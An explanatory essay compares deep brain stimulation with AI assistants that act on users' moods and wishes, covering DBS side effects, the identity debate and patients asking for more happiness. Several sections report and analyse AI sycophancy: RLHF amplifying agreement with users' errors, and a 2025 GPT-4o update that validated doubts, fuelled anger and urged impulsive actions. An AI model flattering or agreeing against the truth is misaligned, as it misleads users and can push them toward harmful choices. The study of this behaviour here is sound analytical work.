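# When AI Systems That Optimize a User's Mental States Cross from Assistance into Manipulation

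## Brain stimulators and AI assistants as systems that act on the mind

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is a treatment in which surgeons implant electrodes in a chosen region of the brain, and a generator under the skin of the chest sends electrical pulses through them. Neurologists use it mainly for movement disorders, but the stimulation can also change a patient's mood and motivation. An AI assistant is a program that converses in ordinary language and carries out tasks for its user. It reaches the brain only through what the user reads or hears, but it can also change how the user feels and what they want. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expected assistants to serve as counselors and companions, and even to help people choose life goals. They also warned that fluent language and heavy personalization leave users open to inappropriate influence.

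When does a system that acts on a person's mind stop assisting them and start manipulating them? Doctors were the first to face a version of this question, with patients whose brain stimulators the doctors could adjust or switch off.

### Deep brain stimulation

Wires under the skin connect the electrodes to the generator, and a doctor or patient adjusts the pulses with an external controller, as *Deep brain stimulation for the treatment of Alzheimer's disease* describes. *Electrical Stimulation of Cells* gives the usual settings as 60 to 130 pulses a second, each lasting 60 to 200 millionths of a second, with a current of a few milliamps. The current may quiet the bodies of nearby nerve cells while exciting their fibers. In Parkinson's disease, the combined effect interrupts abnormal activity in the circuits that control movement.

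The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Medtronic's deep brain stimulation (DBS) system for tremor in 1997, Parkinson's disease in 2002 and epilepsy in 2018, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025). The Parkinson's approval covers people who have had the disease for at least four years and cannot adequately control their symptoms with medication. Fleeting, Gunduz and colleagues (2026) write in *Deep brain stimulation think tank* that surgeons have implanted an estimated 300,000 DBS devices worldwide for neurological and psychiatric conditions.

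DBS is less established as a treatment for depression, where it aims directly at a mental state. The manufacturer Abbott's page *Deep Brain Stimulation Therapy* describes DBS for treatment-resistant depression as investigational. Abbott's trial comparing active with sham stimulation was still recruiting in June 2026, according to CenterWatch's *Treatment ResistAnt Depression Subcallosal CingulatE Network DBS (TRANSCEND)*. Much of what doctors know about the mental effects of DBS comes from patients they were treating for other conditions.

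*The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming* describes the standard procedure for finding the right settings. The clinician tests each contact on the electrode in turn, raising the current in steps of half a milliamp to find the lowest current that helps and the lowest that causes an unwanted effect. The usable range lies between them. Stiffness is the most useful sign because it responds within seconds and depends little on fatigue or cooperation. The clinician checks it by bending and straightening the patient's wrist. At the hospital described in *Stimulation settings in subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation for parkinson's disease*, staff switch the device on about a week after surgery, adjust it over several weeks of rehabilitation, repeat the contact-by-contact test at three months, and revise the settings at six and twelve months. Between visits,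 most patients may change the strength themselves within a range the clinic allows.

A device that works this way is open-loop, meaning it stimulates at a set level until a person changes it. In an interview for *Developing adaptive deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's* (Hannon, 2026), Stanford neurologist Helen Bronte-Stewart compares this to taking two blood pressure drugs without ever measuring your blood pressure. With Medtronic, she led the development of a closed-loop alternative that measures brain activity and adjusts its stimulation in response. The FDA approved it for Parkinson's disease in February 2025 under the name adaptive DBS.

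The adaptive device tracks the electrical rhythm of the nerve cells around the electrode, in a band between 8 and 30 cycles a second. Parkinson's disease makes part of this rhythm abnormally strong. In one of the two modes that the FDA describes, the clinician sets an upper and a lower threshold for the rhythm's strength. The device increases the current when the strength rises above the upper threshold, reduces it when the strength falls below the lower one, and otherwise holds it steady. The other mode uses a single threshold and by default changes the current faster. In both modes, the clinician sets the minimum and maximum current that the algorithm can deliver. The patient can pause the adaptation, which returns the device to a constant level that the clinician chose.

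Open-loop treatment also has a feedback loop in a loose sense, but it runs through the clinic and one cycle can take months. Adaptive DBS moves part of that loop into the implant, where changing the current takes between a quarter of a second and half an hour.

### Training on human ratings

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages of training that shape how ChatGPT responds. Engineers start with a pre-trained model, which has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. They train it further on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct,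 whether it is safe and whether users like it.

People cannot score every response in a long training run, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) set out the mathematics of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model learns a score *r* for each response, such that the probability of raters preferring A to B is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. In the idealized case, training then multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(β*r*) and rescales the results so they add up to one. A larger β means the training pushes harder toward high scores.

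A small preference in the ratings can become a large one in the model's output this way. Suppose raters choose a response that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user 55% of the time, and the model at first gives each response half the time. The difference in score is then about 0.2. With β at 1, the agreeing response rises to 55% of the model's output. With β at 10, it rises to 88%. This tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests is called sycophancy, and it can develop without anyone intending it.

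Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or disputes the model's first answer, and for each they generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several responses, agreement with the user's error increased on those prompts and decreased on the others, so the procedure amplifies any bias in the scores, whether toward agreement or toward the truth.

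It would be too simple to conclude that raters like flattery and models learn it from them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three collections of human ratings. The preferred response was more often the more agreeable one, but by margins of only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common outcome in all three. The lean was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was therefore proper. The same researchers, most of them at Meta, found two further sources of pressure:

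- Developers increasingly let an AI model do the rating, and its written criteria can reward agreement by accident. A rubric for "social harmony" favored responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." Across 20 values that the researchers picked as likely to show the effect, training a small model on rubrics that stressed the value produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than training on rubrics that played it down.
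- A paragraph describing the user, placed just before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average over 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

The second experiment used synthetic users, so its figures show how susceptible the models are but not how often real people encounter the problem.

Agreement also comforts people, so a training signal about answers can end up affecting users' moods and wishes. Someone who complains about a colleague and reads that the anger is justified may become angrier, and someone whose half-formed plan is endorsed may commit to it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that the company said went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions," none of which it had intended. OpenAI was describing the model's replies and reported no measurement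 of their effects on users, so showing that flattering replies change people requires separate evidence.

### Five parts of a system that acts on a mind

*Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Lu and Miao, 2026) divides a closed-loop stimulator into sensing, decoding and stimulation, with an algorithm that compares the brain's current state with a desired one. This division also applies to an assistant, with small changes. The *target state* is the state the system is set to bring about, and the *proxy signal* is the measurable quantity that stands in for it. The *controller*, which may be an algorithm, a person or both, turns the signal into a decision. The *action on the person* is what the system then does. The scheme also adds a *judgement of the result*, because a controller can keep its signal on target while the person gets worse.

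| Part | Adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target state | Easier movement | A satisfied, well-served user; nobody specified a mood |
| Proxy signal | Strength of the 8–30 Hz rhythm near the electrode | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other reward signals |
| Controller | A threshold algorithm, within limits the clinician sets | Reinforcement learning, with OpenAI deciding how much each signal counts |
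| Action on the person | More or less current | More or less agreeable replies |
| Judgement of the result | A clinician's examination of movement and side effects | Automated tests, expert testers and a trial with a small share of users |

The target in the Parkinson's column is a bodily state. For the depression trial, the target would be a mood, and the other four parts would still need to be filled in.

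The last row shows the most instructive difference. A clinician who bends the patient's wrist is checking something other than the rhythm that drives the device, so the examination can reveal that a patient is doing poorly even when the rhythm looks fine. OpenAI's trial with users relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are similar to the signal the company had just added to training. The automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and began to withdraw it three days after the rollout was complete. It has since said it believes that several changes in the update, including the new signal, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy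 in check.

### Four terms

*Autonomy* means governing one's life by one's own values and decisions, which requires understanding and certain capacities as well as being left alone. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* (Lavazza, 2018) adds that, for anyone with a device in the brain, autonomy also requires that nobody read or alter their mental states without consent in order to condition the person.

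*Authenticity* is the degree to which a desire, mood or value is the person's own rather than alien or imposed. A natural origin does not guarantee authenticity. Glannon (2014), in *Philosophical reflections on therapeutic brain stimulation*, points out that many psychiatric patients experience their illness as something that has hijacked them.

The *sense of agency* is the experience of being the source of one's actions and states. It can differ from actual control. Glannon notes that a person can control an action without being aware of it, as in most everyday movement.

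*Manipulation* is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses instead of engaging it. Philosophers disagree about the boundary, particularly about whether manipulation requires intent.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A brain stimulator's current acts on a circuit regardless of what the patient thinks of it. An assistant works through words, so a user has defenses the patient lacks, such as doubting a sentence, asking for the reasons behind it or showing it to a friend. The conversation also leaves a transcript that others can inspect. But the effects of an assistant's words are harder to isolate. If a patient's mood lifts when a clinician raises the current, the clinician can lower the current again and see what happens. An assistant often informs, consoles and flatters in the same reply, and because it does all three through words, nobody can separate good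 influence from bad by mechanism alone.

Consent differs just as much. A DBS patient has a diagnosis, has usually tried drugs that didn't work well enough, and agrees to an operation that risks infection and bleeding in the brain. *Neurostimulation device infection control in China and the United States* cites a pooled infection rate of 5.0% over 15,842 procedures. The FDA also rules out patients who cannot operate the controller and have nobody to help them. A person who opens an assistant on a phone has usually had no examination, and has no follow-up appointment and no diagnosis to define which state of mind would count as an improvement. On balance this makes the AI case harder, because a clinic provides a target, a baseline and someone responsible for judging the result, while the developer of a consumer product has to find all of these elsewhere. But trying an assistant requires no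 surgery, so a developer needs much less justification than a surgeon for letting someone begin.

A clinician sets a device's limits for one patient, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* acknowledged that a single default personality could not capture every preference among them. At that scale, a change that harms one user in ten thousand harms 50,000 people. Scale also makes influence easier to measure. One comparison of adaptive with constant DBS that Lu and Miao cite had five patients, while a developer can randomly assign many thousands of users to two versions of a model and detect effects far too small for a clinical trial to find. The developer can also undo a mistake quickly, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update in about a day. But a trial of any size detects only the effects it measures. OpenAI tried the update on a small number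 of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like the new model, but that did not establish that it was harmless.

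## What brain stimulation does to mood, identity and agency

Most of the evidence on how DBS affects the mind comes from Parkinson's patients. It is much better on whether stimulation can change a person's mood or behavior than on how often it does.

Surgeons treating Parkinson's disease usually target the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. As Pomes, D'Urso and colleagues (2025) explain in *Psychiatric Outcomes of Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, the upper outer part of the nucleus mainly serves movement, another part serves thinking, and the lower inner part connects to circuits that regulate mood and impulses. Surgeons want to stimulate the movement part, but the current can spread to the others.

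### Mania and disinhibition

The most direct evidence concerns hypomania, a milder form of mania in which a person becomes unusually elated, energetic and talkative. *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2021) describes 22 Parkinson's patients who became elated while clinicians were first programming their stimulators. Recordings from the operation showed that the electrode contact that set off the elation was, on average, about 2 millimeters above the point where a slow rhythm of 4 to 7 cycles a second was strongest. Earlier studies had linked slow rhythms in the lower part of the subthalamic nucleus to emotion. The study included only patients who reacted this way, so it cannot be used to estimate how often stimulation causes hypomania.

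Some episodes are severe. A 2024 systematic review, *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, lists grandiosity, sleeplessness and racing thoughts, and one of its studies reported delusions and hallucinations. Some patients gambled or drove dangerously. Clinicians could end such episodes by turning the stimulation down or switching to a higher contact on the electrode. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man with electrodes in the same nucleus. On the second day after surgery he attacked hospital staff and his own family, and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His doctors found that the aggression varied with the strength of the current, which would not be expected if it had another cause, such as the surgery itself. They controlled the aggression with a moderate dose of an antipsychotic drug.

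Pomes and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of subthalamic stimulation with 10 to 149 patients each. Elation and impulsiveness usually appeared soon after surgery and were temporary. Stimulation of the inner part of the nucleus made them more likely, and voltages above 3 volts may have too. The reviewers found no eligible randomized trial that focused on psychiatric outcomes. Short laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on risk-taking. In one cited by Pomes and colleagues, patients took fewer risks in a gambling task during stimulation. In another, described in *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, they took more risks when the current went to the electrode's lower contacts. The position of the contact may explain the difference.

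Hypomania also occurs with other stimulation targets. *Long‐Term Efficacy and Resting‐State Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Changes* cites a study of five patients with bipolar disorder who had electrodes in the ventral anterior limb of the internal capsule, a bundle of nerve fibers. Four had hypomanic episodes, which ended after doctors adjusted the stimulation and the patients' drugs.

### Gambling and hypersexuality

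*Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) discusses an elderly man who developed aggressive hypersexuality during subthalamic stimulation. After satisfying an urge, he was "back to his normal self," and he admitted that he could not control his unwanted urges.

The larger studies are less one-sided than cases like this one, which suggest that DBS makes people lose control of themselves. Parkinson's drugs, which act on the brain's dopamine system, can themselves cause impulse control disorders, which are compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behavior. Because stimulation relieves the movement symptoms, doctors can prescribe less of the drugs, and the compulsions often fade.

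The figures below come from a 2020 review, *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*; a German Society of Neurology guideline, *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*; and a 2012 study of patient records, *Effects of STN and GPi Deep Brain Stimulation on Impulse Control Disorders*. The patients in the first two had electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus. Those in the third had them either there or in the internal globus pallidus, another target for movement disorders, and the diagnoses did not differ by target.

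| Kind of study | Patients | Had a disorder before surgery | Outcome for those patients | New cases after surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 studies pooled | 582 | 162 | 139 improved | 38, mostly temporary |
| Prospective study | 217 | 23 | 22 recovered fully | 8 |
| Study of patient records | 159 | 7 | 2 recovered | 17 |

New impulse control disorders appeared in roughly 4 to 11% of patients after DBS, but these rates are probably not very reliable. *Medications, Deep Brain Stimulation, and Other Factors Influencing Impulse Control Disorders* cites a survey in which 67% of Parkinson's centers reported new cases after DBS, although only 13% used consistent, formal tools to assess them. The other centers may well have missed cases.

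The recoveries are also weak evidence that the current itself restrains impulses. A 2026 review, *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, cites a 12-month study in which DBS patients ended up with symptoms about as severe as those of patients who had no surgery. Lower doses of medication largely explained the DBS patients' early improvement.

### Apathy

In the long run, patients with subthalamic stimulation are more likely to have too little drive than too much. In one cohort that Pomes and colleagues cite, 3% of patients had apathy before surgery and 25% had it an average of six years later, often without depression. Another study found no significant change in apathy at six months.

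Doctors suspect that the reduction in dopamine drugs contributes to apathy here too, since a rapid cut can leave patients tired, joyless and emotionally flat. But studies have not consistently found more apathy in the patients whose doses fell most. Parkinson's disease can also cause apathy and worsens over six years, so the before-and-after figures alone do not show how much of the increase the stimulation caused.

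### Relief from depression

Mood changes are usually a side effect of brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, but they are the aim when it is used to treat depression. In *Aspiring to Autonomy*, Davis (2023) analyzed interviews with depression patients in a trial at Emory University led by the neurologist Helen Mayberg. The researchers stimulated the subcallosal cingulate, a region deep in the middle of the frontal lobes. Before surgery, a patient Davis calls Susan compared her illness to treading water in a colorless ocean, with no desire to swim and see whether there was anything else. Asked what she would notice if the depression lifted, she said she would be able to care about things.

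A year after the operation, Susan said that the treatment had first taken a weight off her and let her see color and feel some hope. Later she began to connect with other people, became more spontaneous and spoke up more at work, and she thought "maybe that's how I am at my core." She eventually met the trial's criteria for full remission. Relief from depression may begin suddenly, but Davis stresses that recovery takes much more than "the flip of a switch." Susan also had weekly interviews with psychiatrists and a course of cognitive behavioral therapy, so it is impossible to tell from her account how much of the change came from the stimulation. Her case also doesn't show how often the treatment works.

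Whether a change counts as a side effect depends partly on who is treating the patient. Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen (2020) discuss interviews that Thomson and colleagues conducted with 16 clinicians in *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*. Clinicians who treated movement disorders described "personality changes", most of them temporary. Those who treated psychiatric conditions did not use that term and saw a change as either an adverse event or a return to who the patient had been before the illness.

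Even when doctors intend to change a patient's mental state, they can change more than they meant to. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a 60-year-old patient who suddenly developed a distinct preference for Johnny Cash's music after receiving stimulation of the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuit.

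### Feeling like a robot and feeling like oneself

The ethical debate about DBS grew quickly after a few interview studies of Parkinson's patients in the 2000s. Pugh recounts that some patients no longer recognized themselves, and one reported, "I do not feel like myself anymore." Others said they felt like a robot or an electric doll. Gilbert and colleagues think the robot and doll remarks probably concerned body image, meaning the discomfort of having wires and a generator in one's body. Critics reply that people act through their bodies, so an altered body image can also threaten their sense of agency. The published remarks are too short to show which reading is right.

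Leuenberger (2021), in *Losing Meaning*, suggests why a change might feel alien even when it is pleasant. People usually understand a feeling through their reasons and their history, as when someone is overjoyed at winning a tournament because she trained for it all her life. A person can also explain a feeling by its physical cause, for example by blaming a burst of anger on hunger. That explanation may be true, and it can be a relief, but the person then no longer learns anything from the anger about what they value. A stimulator makes physical explanations easy to give, so the patient may wonder whether other feelings, such as love for a spouse, are also only the result of a brain process.

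Many patients describe the opposite experience. In an interview study of Parkinson's patients that Pugh discusses, Gilbert and other colleagues distinguished *deteriorative* estrangement, in which patients feel powerless and feel that their self has deteriorated, from *restorative* estrangement, in which an involuntary change seems to bring back the person they were before the disease. The type of estrangement a patient experienced was related to how they had seen themselves and their illness before surgery.

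Mosley and colleagues interviewed 10 Parkinson's patients and their caregivers, in a study that Gilbert and colleagues summarize. All the patients had developed psychiatric or behavioral symptoms after subthalamic DBS that lessened after doctors adjusted the stimulation or moved the electrode. Some interviewees said that DBS had let a younger, more energetic self re-emerge. Some patients felt that the stimulation had overridden their autonomy, especially when their behavior had bad consequences, but none thought that it had changed their identity. Because the study selected patients whose behavior had changed seriously, this is fairly strong evidence against assuming that such a change feels like becoming someone else.

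In *Becoming more oneself?*, Sanneke de Haan and colleagues report interviews with 18 patients who had DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder. According to Pugh, some thought they had changed as people because they could now do things their compulsions had prevented. Others thought that only a new outlook on life would make them different people, and that they had not acquired one.

Families also notice changes in patients. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* (2021), a caregiver said that a man who had never cried at films now cried at them immediately. A few participants described someone who had become irritable, selfish or withdrawn. Some of these changes disappeared within months and others remained.

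### How common the changes are

Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, argued that ethicists had built a large literature on very little evidence. They reviewed more than 1,535 articles for evidence that DBS alters personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy or the self. They found a growing number of theoretical papers that mentioned such changes, but few studies that had collected patient data. Much of the theory relied on single case reports. In a later reply to critics, they worried that a patient who reads that DBS changes personality might delay or refuse an operation that would help.

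The critics objected to the method as well as the conclusion:

- Bluhm and Cabrera said that the search terms were too narrow and had left out relevant interview studies. They added that randomized trials are poor at detecting rare side effects, and that a rate reveals little about what patients go through or how to help them.
- Snoek and colleagues thought that even a small risk of such changes matters ethically. They also complained that Gilbert's group had lumped six different concepts together without defining them.
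- Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, asked how ethicists should match their claims to the evidence. They proposed comparing the same patient under different conditions, and using what scientists know about the stimulated circuits where direct evidence is missing.

Gilbert and colleagues conceded that their search had limits and said they had never meant it as a systematic review. They still argued that interviews can establish what patients experience but not that the current caused it. A large enough trial can detect rare effects, and if the effects are rare, the literature has exaggerated them. They also doubted that switching the device off would always show whether it had caused the effects, because years of stimulation may alter the connections between nerve cells. They advised remaining agnostic until better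 data arrived.

The imbalance they described has persisted. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review of the previous ten years, included 77 publications. Of these, 65 were opinion pieces, commentaries or literature reviews, 10 were interview studies, and only 2 reported quantitative data.

The best recent evidence on valued traits comes from *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). The study recruited consecutive Parkinson's patients at the Cleveland Clinic, most of whom received subthalamic electrodes. Before surgery, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing, such as humor, kindness or independence. The patient and a care partner separately rated how strongly the patient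 showed each one, both then and again six and twelve months after surgery. Forty-nine pairs completed the study.

On average, patients' and care partners' ratings of the valued characteristics rose. The researchers also counted individual changes of at least one standard deviation between the first rating and the six-month rating. By the patients' own ratings, 23 had gained in at least one characteristic and 4 had lost, compared with 21 and 4 by the care partners' ratings. Improvement in movement did not predict improvement in the characteristics.

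This study avoids the main weakness of earlier work, which often asked patients to remember what they had been like years before. But it is small, and four losses among 49 patients are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 20%. It also had no comparison group without surgery, and a loss of one standard deviation may not matter in daily life. The three ratings could also miss a new and unwelcome trait, since a man who had named his humor, kindness and honesty could keep all three and start gambling. The researchers partly made up for this by asking for a rating of how far the patient's whole self had changed since the disease began.

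Comparisons with medical treatment are also reassuring on average. *Neuropsychological outcomes comparing deep brain stimulation and best medical treatment*, a meta-analysis from June 2026, pooled four studies with 683 patients and found no significant difference on a standard scale of mental, behavioral and mood problems. The estimated difference was 0.09 points in favor of DBS (95% confidence interval from 0.38 in favor to 0.21 against). An average like this can hide a few patients who became much worse among many who became slightly better. For psychiatric surgery, *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (2025) concludes that changes in personality or identity are not the norm and are typically mild and temporary.

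Gilbert and colleagues seem right that the literature made identity changes sound more common than anyone had shown them to be. But clinicians can start and stop some episodes of mania by adjusting the current, which is good evidence that DBS sometimes causes serious changes in mood and behavior.

### What else could explain a change

Parkinson's disease itself alters mood, motivation and judgment. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* (2019), a reply by Kubu and colleagues to Gilbert, explains why James Parkinson was wrong to write in his original description that the disease left "the senses and intellect" uninjured. The disease damages several chemical systems and many brain regions, including some involved in emotion and inhibition. A patient who becomes apathetic five years after surgery might have become apathetic without the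 surgery.

Reduced medication is harder to classify. A researcher studying what the current does to the brain has to separate its effects from those of the lower dose. A patient deciding whether to have surgery mainly wants to know what will happen afterward, which includes the effects of the lower dose.

Recovery can itself be difficult. Patients are suddenly well enough to work, travel and take responsibility, and they may no longer fit the marriage or routine that formed around their illness. Researchers call this strain the "burden of normality". Merner and colleagues point out that one of the studies that started the debate attributed its patients' social difficulties to this readjustment rather than to a direct change in personality.

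Family expectations affect how the patient adjusts and how that adjustment is assessed. Pugh cites research showing that people tend to regard someone's "true self" as good. A wife may therefore say that her husband is himself again if she welcomes his new energy, or that the device has changed him if she finds it exhausting.

Most of these problems also arise in studies of AI users. People may turn to a companion program when they are lonely or distressed, and their mood may then recover or worsen for unrelated reasons. Users who expect the program to help may report that it did, and relatives who dislike it may see harm. If a user sees friends less after starting to use an assistant, the resulting loneliness is like the reduced dose of medication, because it is a consequence of using the assistant even though the replies did not cause it directly. The burden of normality is a weaker parallel,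 since most users are not recovering from a disabling illness. Random assignment deals with the first problem by spreading distressed people evenly between the groups. It does not remove expectations, because users know whether they are talking to an assistant, although they need not know which version they have.

### Whether a change matters

Pugh argues that people in the debate often talk past each other because they use the same words for different things. The clearest example is "identity". One sense of the word, numerical identity, concerns whether the person who wakes up after surgery is the same individual who went in. On the philosopher Derek Parfit's account, this depends on how many memories, intentions, beliefs and desires carry over from day to day, and the number must be at least half of what carries over in nearly every actual person. DBS is very unlikely to push anyone below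 that threshold.

The other sense, narrative identity, is who someone is, as shown by their values, character and life story. DBS could plausibly change it, but philosophers disagree about when it does. Marya Schechtman requires that people be able to explain the important turns in their story, and that the story fit the facts. A new motive that came straight from an electrode may fail this test. Françoise Baylis replies that the patient can explain the motive by saying they chose to have DBS. She adds that if every disruption of a life story threatens identity, then illness does too, and the claim that DBS threatens it becomes trivial.

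"Personality" causes similar confusion. Psychologists usually measure it as a set of stable traits, and there is little evidence that DBS changes those traits. But Pugh cites a study of 27 Parkinson's patients in which interviews revealed important changes that the standard questionnaires had missed. The questionnaires also give conflicting results. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a 2016 review of the available instruments, describes one study in which personality traits improved in 35% of patients and worsened in another 35%, and a second by the same researchers that found no change.

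Clearer definitions would settle some of these disputes, but Pugh thinks they would not settle whether a change matters morally. The patient who came to prefer Johnny Cash had certainly changed, but it is hard to see what was wrong with that. Patients' feelings about a change do not settle the question either, since some OCD patients disliked a change and still thought it reflected who they were.

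Pugh separates changes in behavior from changes in values to decide which changes matter for autonomy. The man with hypersexuality acted on urges that he rejected, like the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "unwilling addict," who takes a drug while wishing not to want it. The man's autonomy suffered, but he could still use his own values to judge whether easier movement was worth the side effect. If stimulation changes a patient's values, the patient can no longer judge the treatment independently, because it has altered the values they would use to judge it.

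Such cases may be rare. The interviews with OCD patients suggest that their behavior changed while their basic values did not. Pugh also denies that a change in values always undermines autonomy, since people revise their values throughout life and may endorse the result. Depression complicates the matter because a treatment that restores the ability to care about things is supposed to change how the patient values them. In practice, the difficulty arises when a patient makes one decision with the current on and another with it off. This is a pressing problem for someone like the man who had to choose between being able to move and being free of mania. Pugh doubts that doctors can always determine from existing medical ethics which decision to respect.

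## Who decides how good a person should feel

Patients and clinicians rarely disagree about the goal of brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, because both want easier movement. When stimulation affects mood, a patient may ask for more happiness than the clinician is willing to provide, and no physical examination can determine the right amount.

### A request to be "a little happier"

"How Happy Is Too Happy?", a 2012 paper by the neurologist Matthis Synofzik, the psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer and the medical ethicist Joseph Fins, describes such a disagreement. The science writer Lone Frank retells the case in *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, published in Nautilus. The patient was a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and anxiety. A few years earlier, surgeons had placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, and the stimulation had eased his symptoms.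 When the stimulator's battery was due for replacement, he went to a hospital in Tübingen, where Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts to find the best one. At each setting, he asked the man to rate his well-being, anxiety and inner tension from 1 to 10.

| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | About normal (no figure given) | About normal (no figure given) |
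| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" (no figure given) | 7 |

At 4 volts, the setting that felt best, the man smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts his ecstasy was almost out of control, and his anxiety was nearly as bad as at 1 volt. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which would also make the $5,000 battery last longer.

Anyone going by the two ratings alone would have chosen 4 volts, where both were as good as the scale allowed. The ratings at 4 volts did not indicate what would happen at 5. They also came from a single session, so they could not show how the man would sleep, work or treat other people after a month at 4 volts.

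The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up after all. He felt fine, but thought he needed to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that a person's mood should have room to vary naturally, so that good events can still feel good. The man gave in and agreed to regular checkups, but he soon stopped coming and the clinic lost track of him. Frank wonders whether he found a doctor who was willing to raise the voltage.

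Synofzik and his colleagues argue that doctors need not exceed established therapeutic levels simply because a patient wants them to, just as patients do not set their own pacemakers. Frank objects that although few people know how to regulate a heartbeat, everyone is an expert on their own mood. She is partly right. The man knew better than anyone how he felt at 4 volts, but he had no experience of living that way.

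The three researchers objected to raising someone's happiness with an electric current because nobody had shown that it benefits the person, and because it is expensive, at about $20,000 for the system and another $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care. They did not think it inherently wrong. The cost is a good reason not to operate on a healthy person who wants to feel better, but it hardly applies to a man who already has the electrodes and would mainly use up his battery sooner. The lack of evidence is a better reason to refuse him, but it could also have justified a small increase in stimulation followed by an early checkup, which would have produced some evidence.

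### Happy, with the same compulsions

*Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* (Schermer, 2011) discusses a starker case that the Dutch psychiatrist Damiaan Denys described to a newspaper. A young woman received deep brain stimulation for OCD. Her compulsions did not lessen, but at one setting she suddenly felt very happy, and she asked Denys to leave the device as it was because she finally felt well. He replied that his job was to rid her of her complaints and that he would switch the device off. He told the newspaper that otherwise his profession would be "in the business of trading happiness."

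The patient in Tübingen wanted a further benefit from a treatment that had already worked. Happiness was the only benefit the Dutch patient got, and Denys put an end to it.

One way to avoid the problem is to call the woman's happiness a symptom. Elation can be a sign of mania, but a better mood can also mean that an accompanying depression has lifted. Schermer considers both possibilities but warns that treating her feelings as an illness makes them easier to dismiss. Stimulation may well improve someone's mood without causing mania.

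### Whether happiness is a doctor's business

Denys relied on a view of what medicine is for that, as Schermer shows, depends on a contested definition of health. Christopher Boorse and Norman Daniels define health as functioning in the way that is normal for the species. By that definition, treating compulsions is medicine, but cheering up a patient whose compulsions continue is not. Lennart Nordenfelt instead considers people completely healthy if their body and mind allow them to achieve their vital goals in accepted circumstances. If happiness was one of the woman's vital goals, the stimulation may have made her healthier. But his definition also makes an athlete unhealthy if her vital goal is to excel at the high jump and she cannot, so performance-enhancing drugs would count as treatment for her. Almost any improvement would count as treatment under the World Health Organization's definition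 of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being.

As Schermer points out, the fact that doctors already prescribe beta blockers for stage fright and perform cosmetic surgery doesn't prove that they should.

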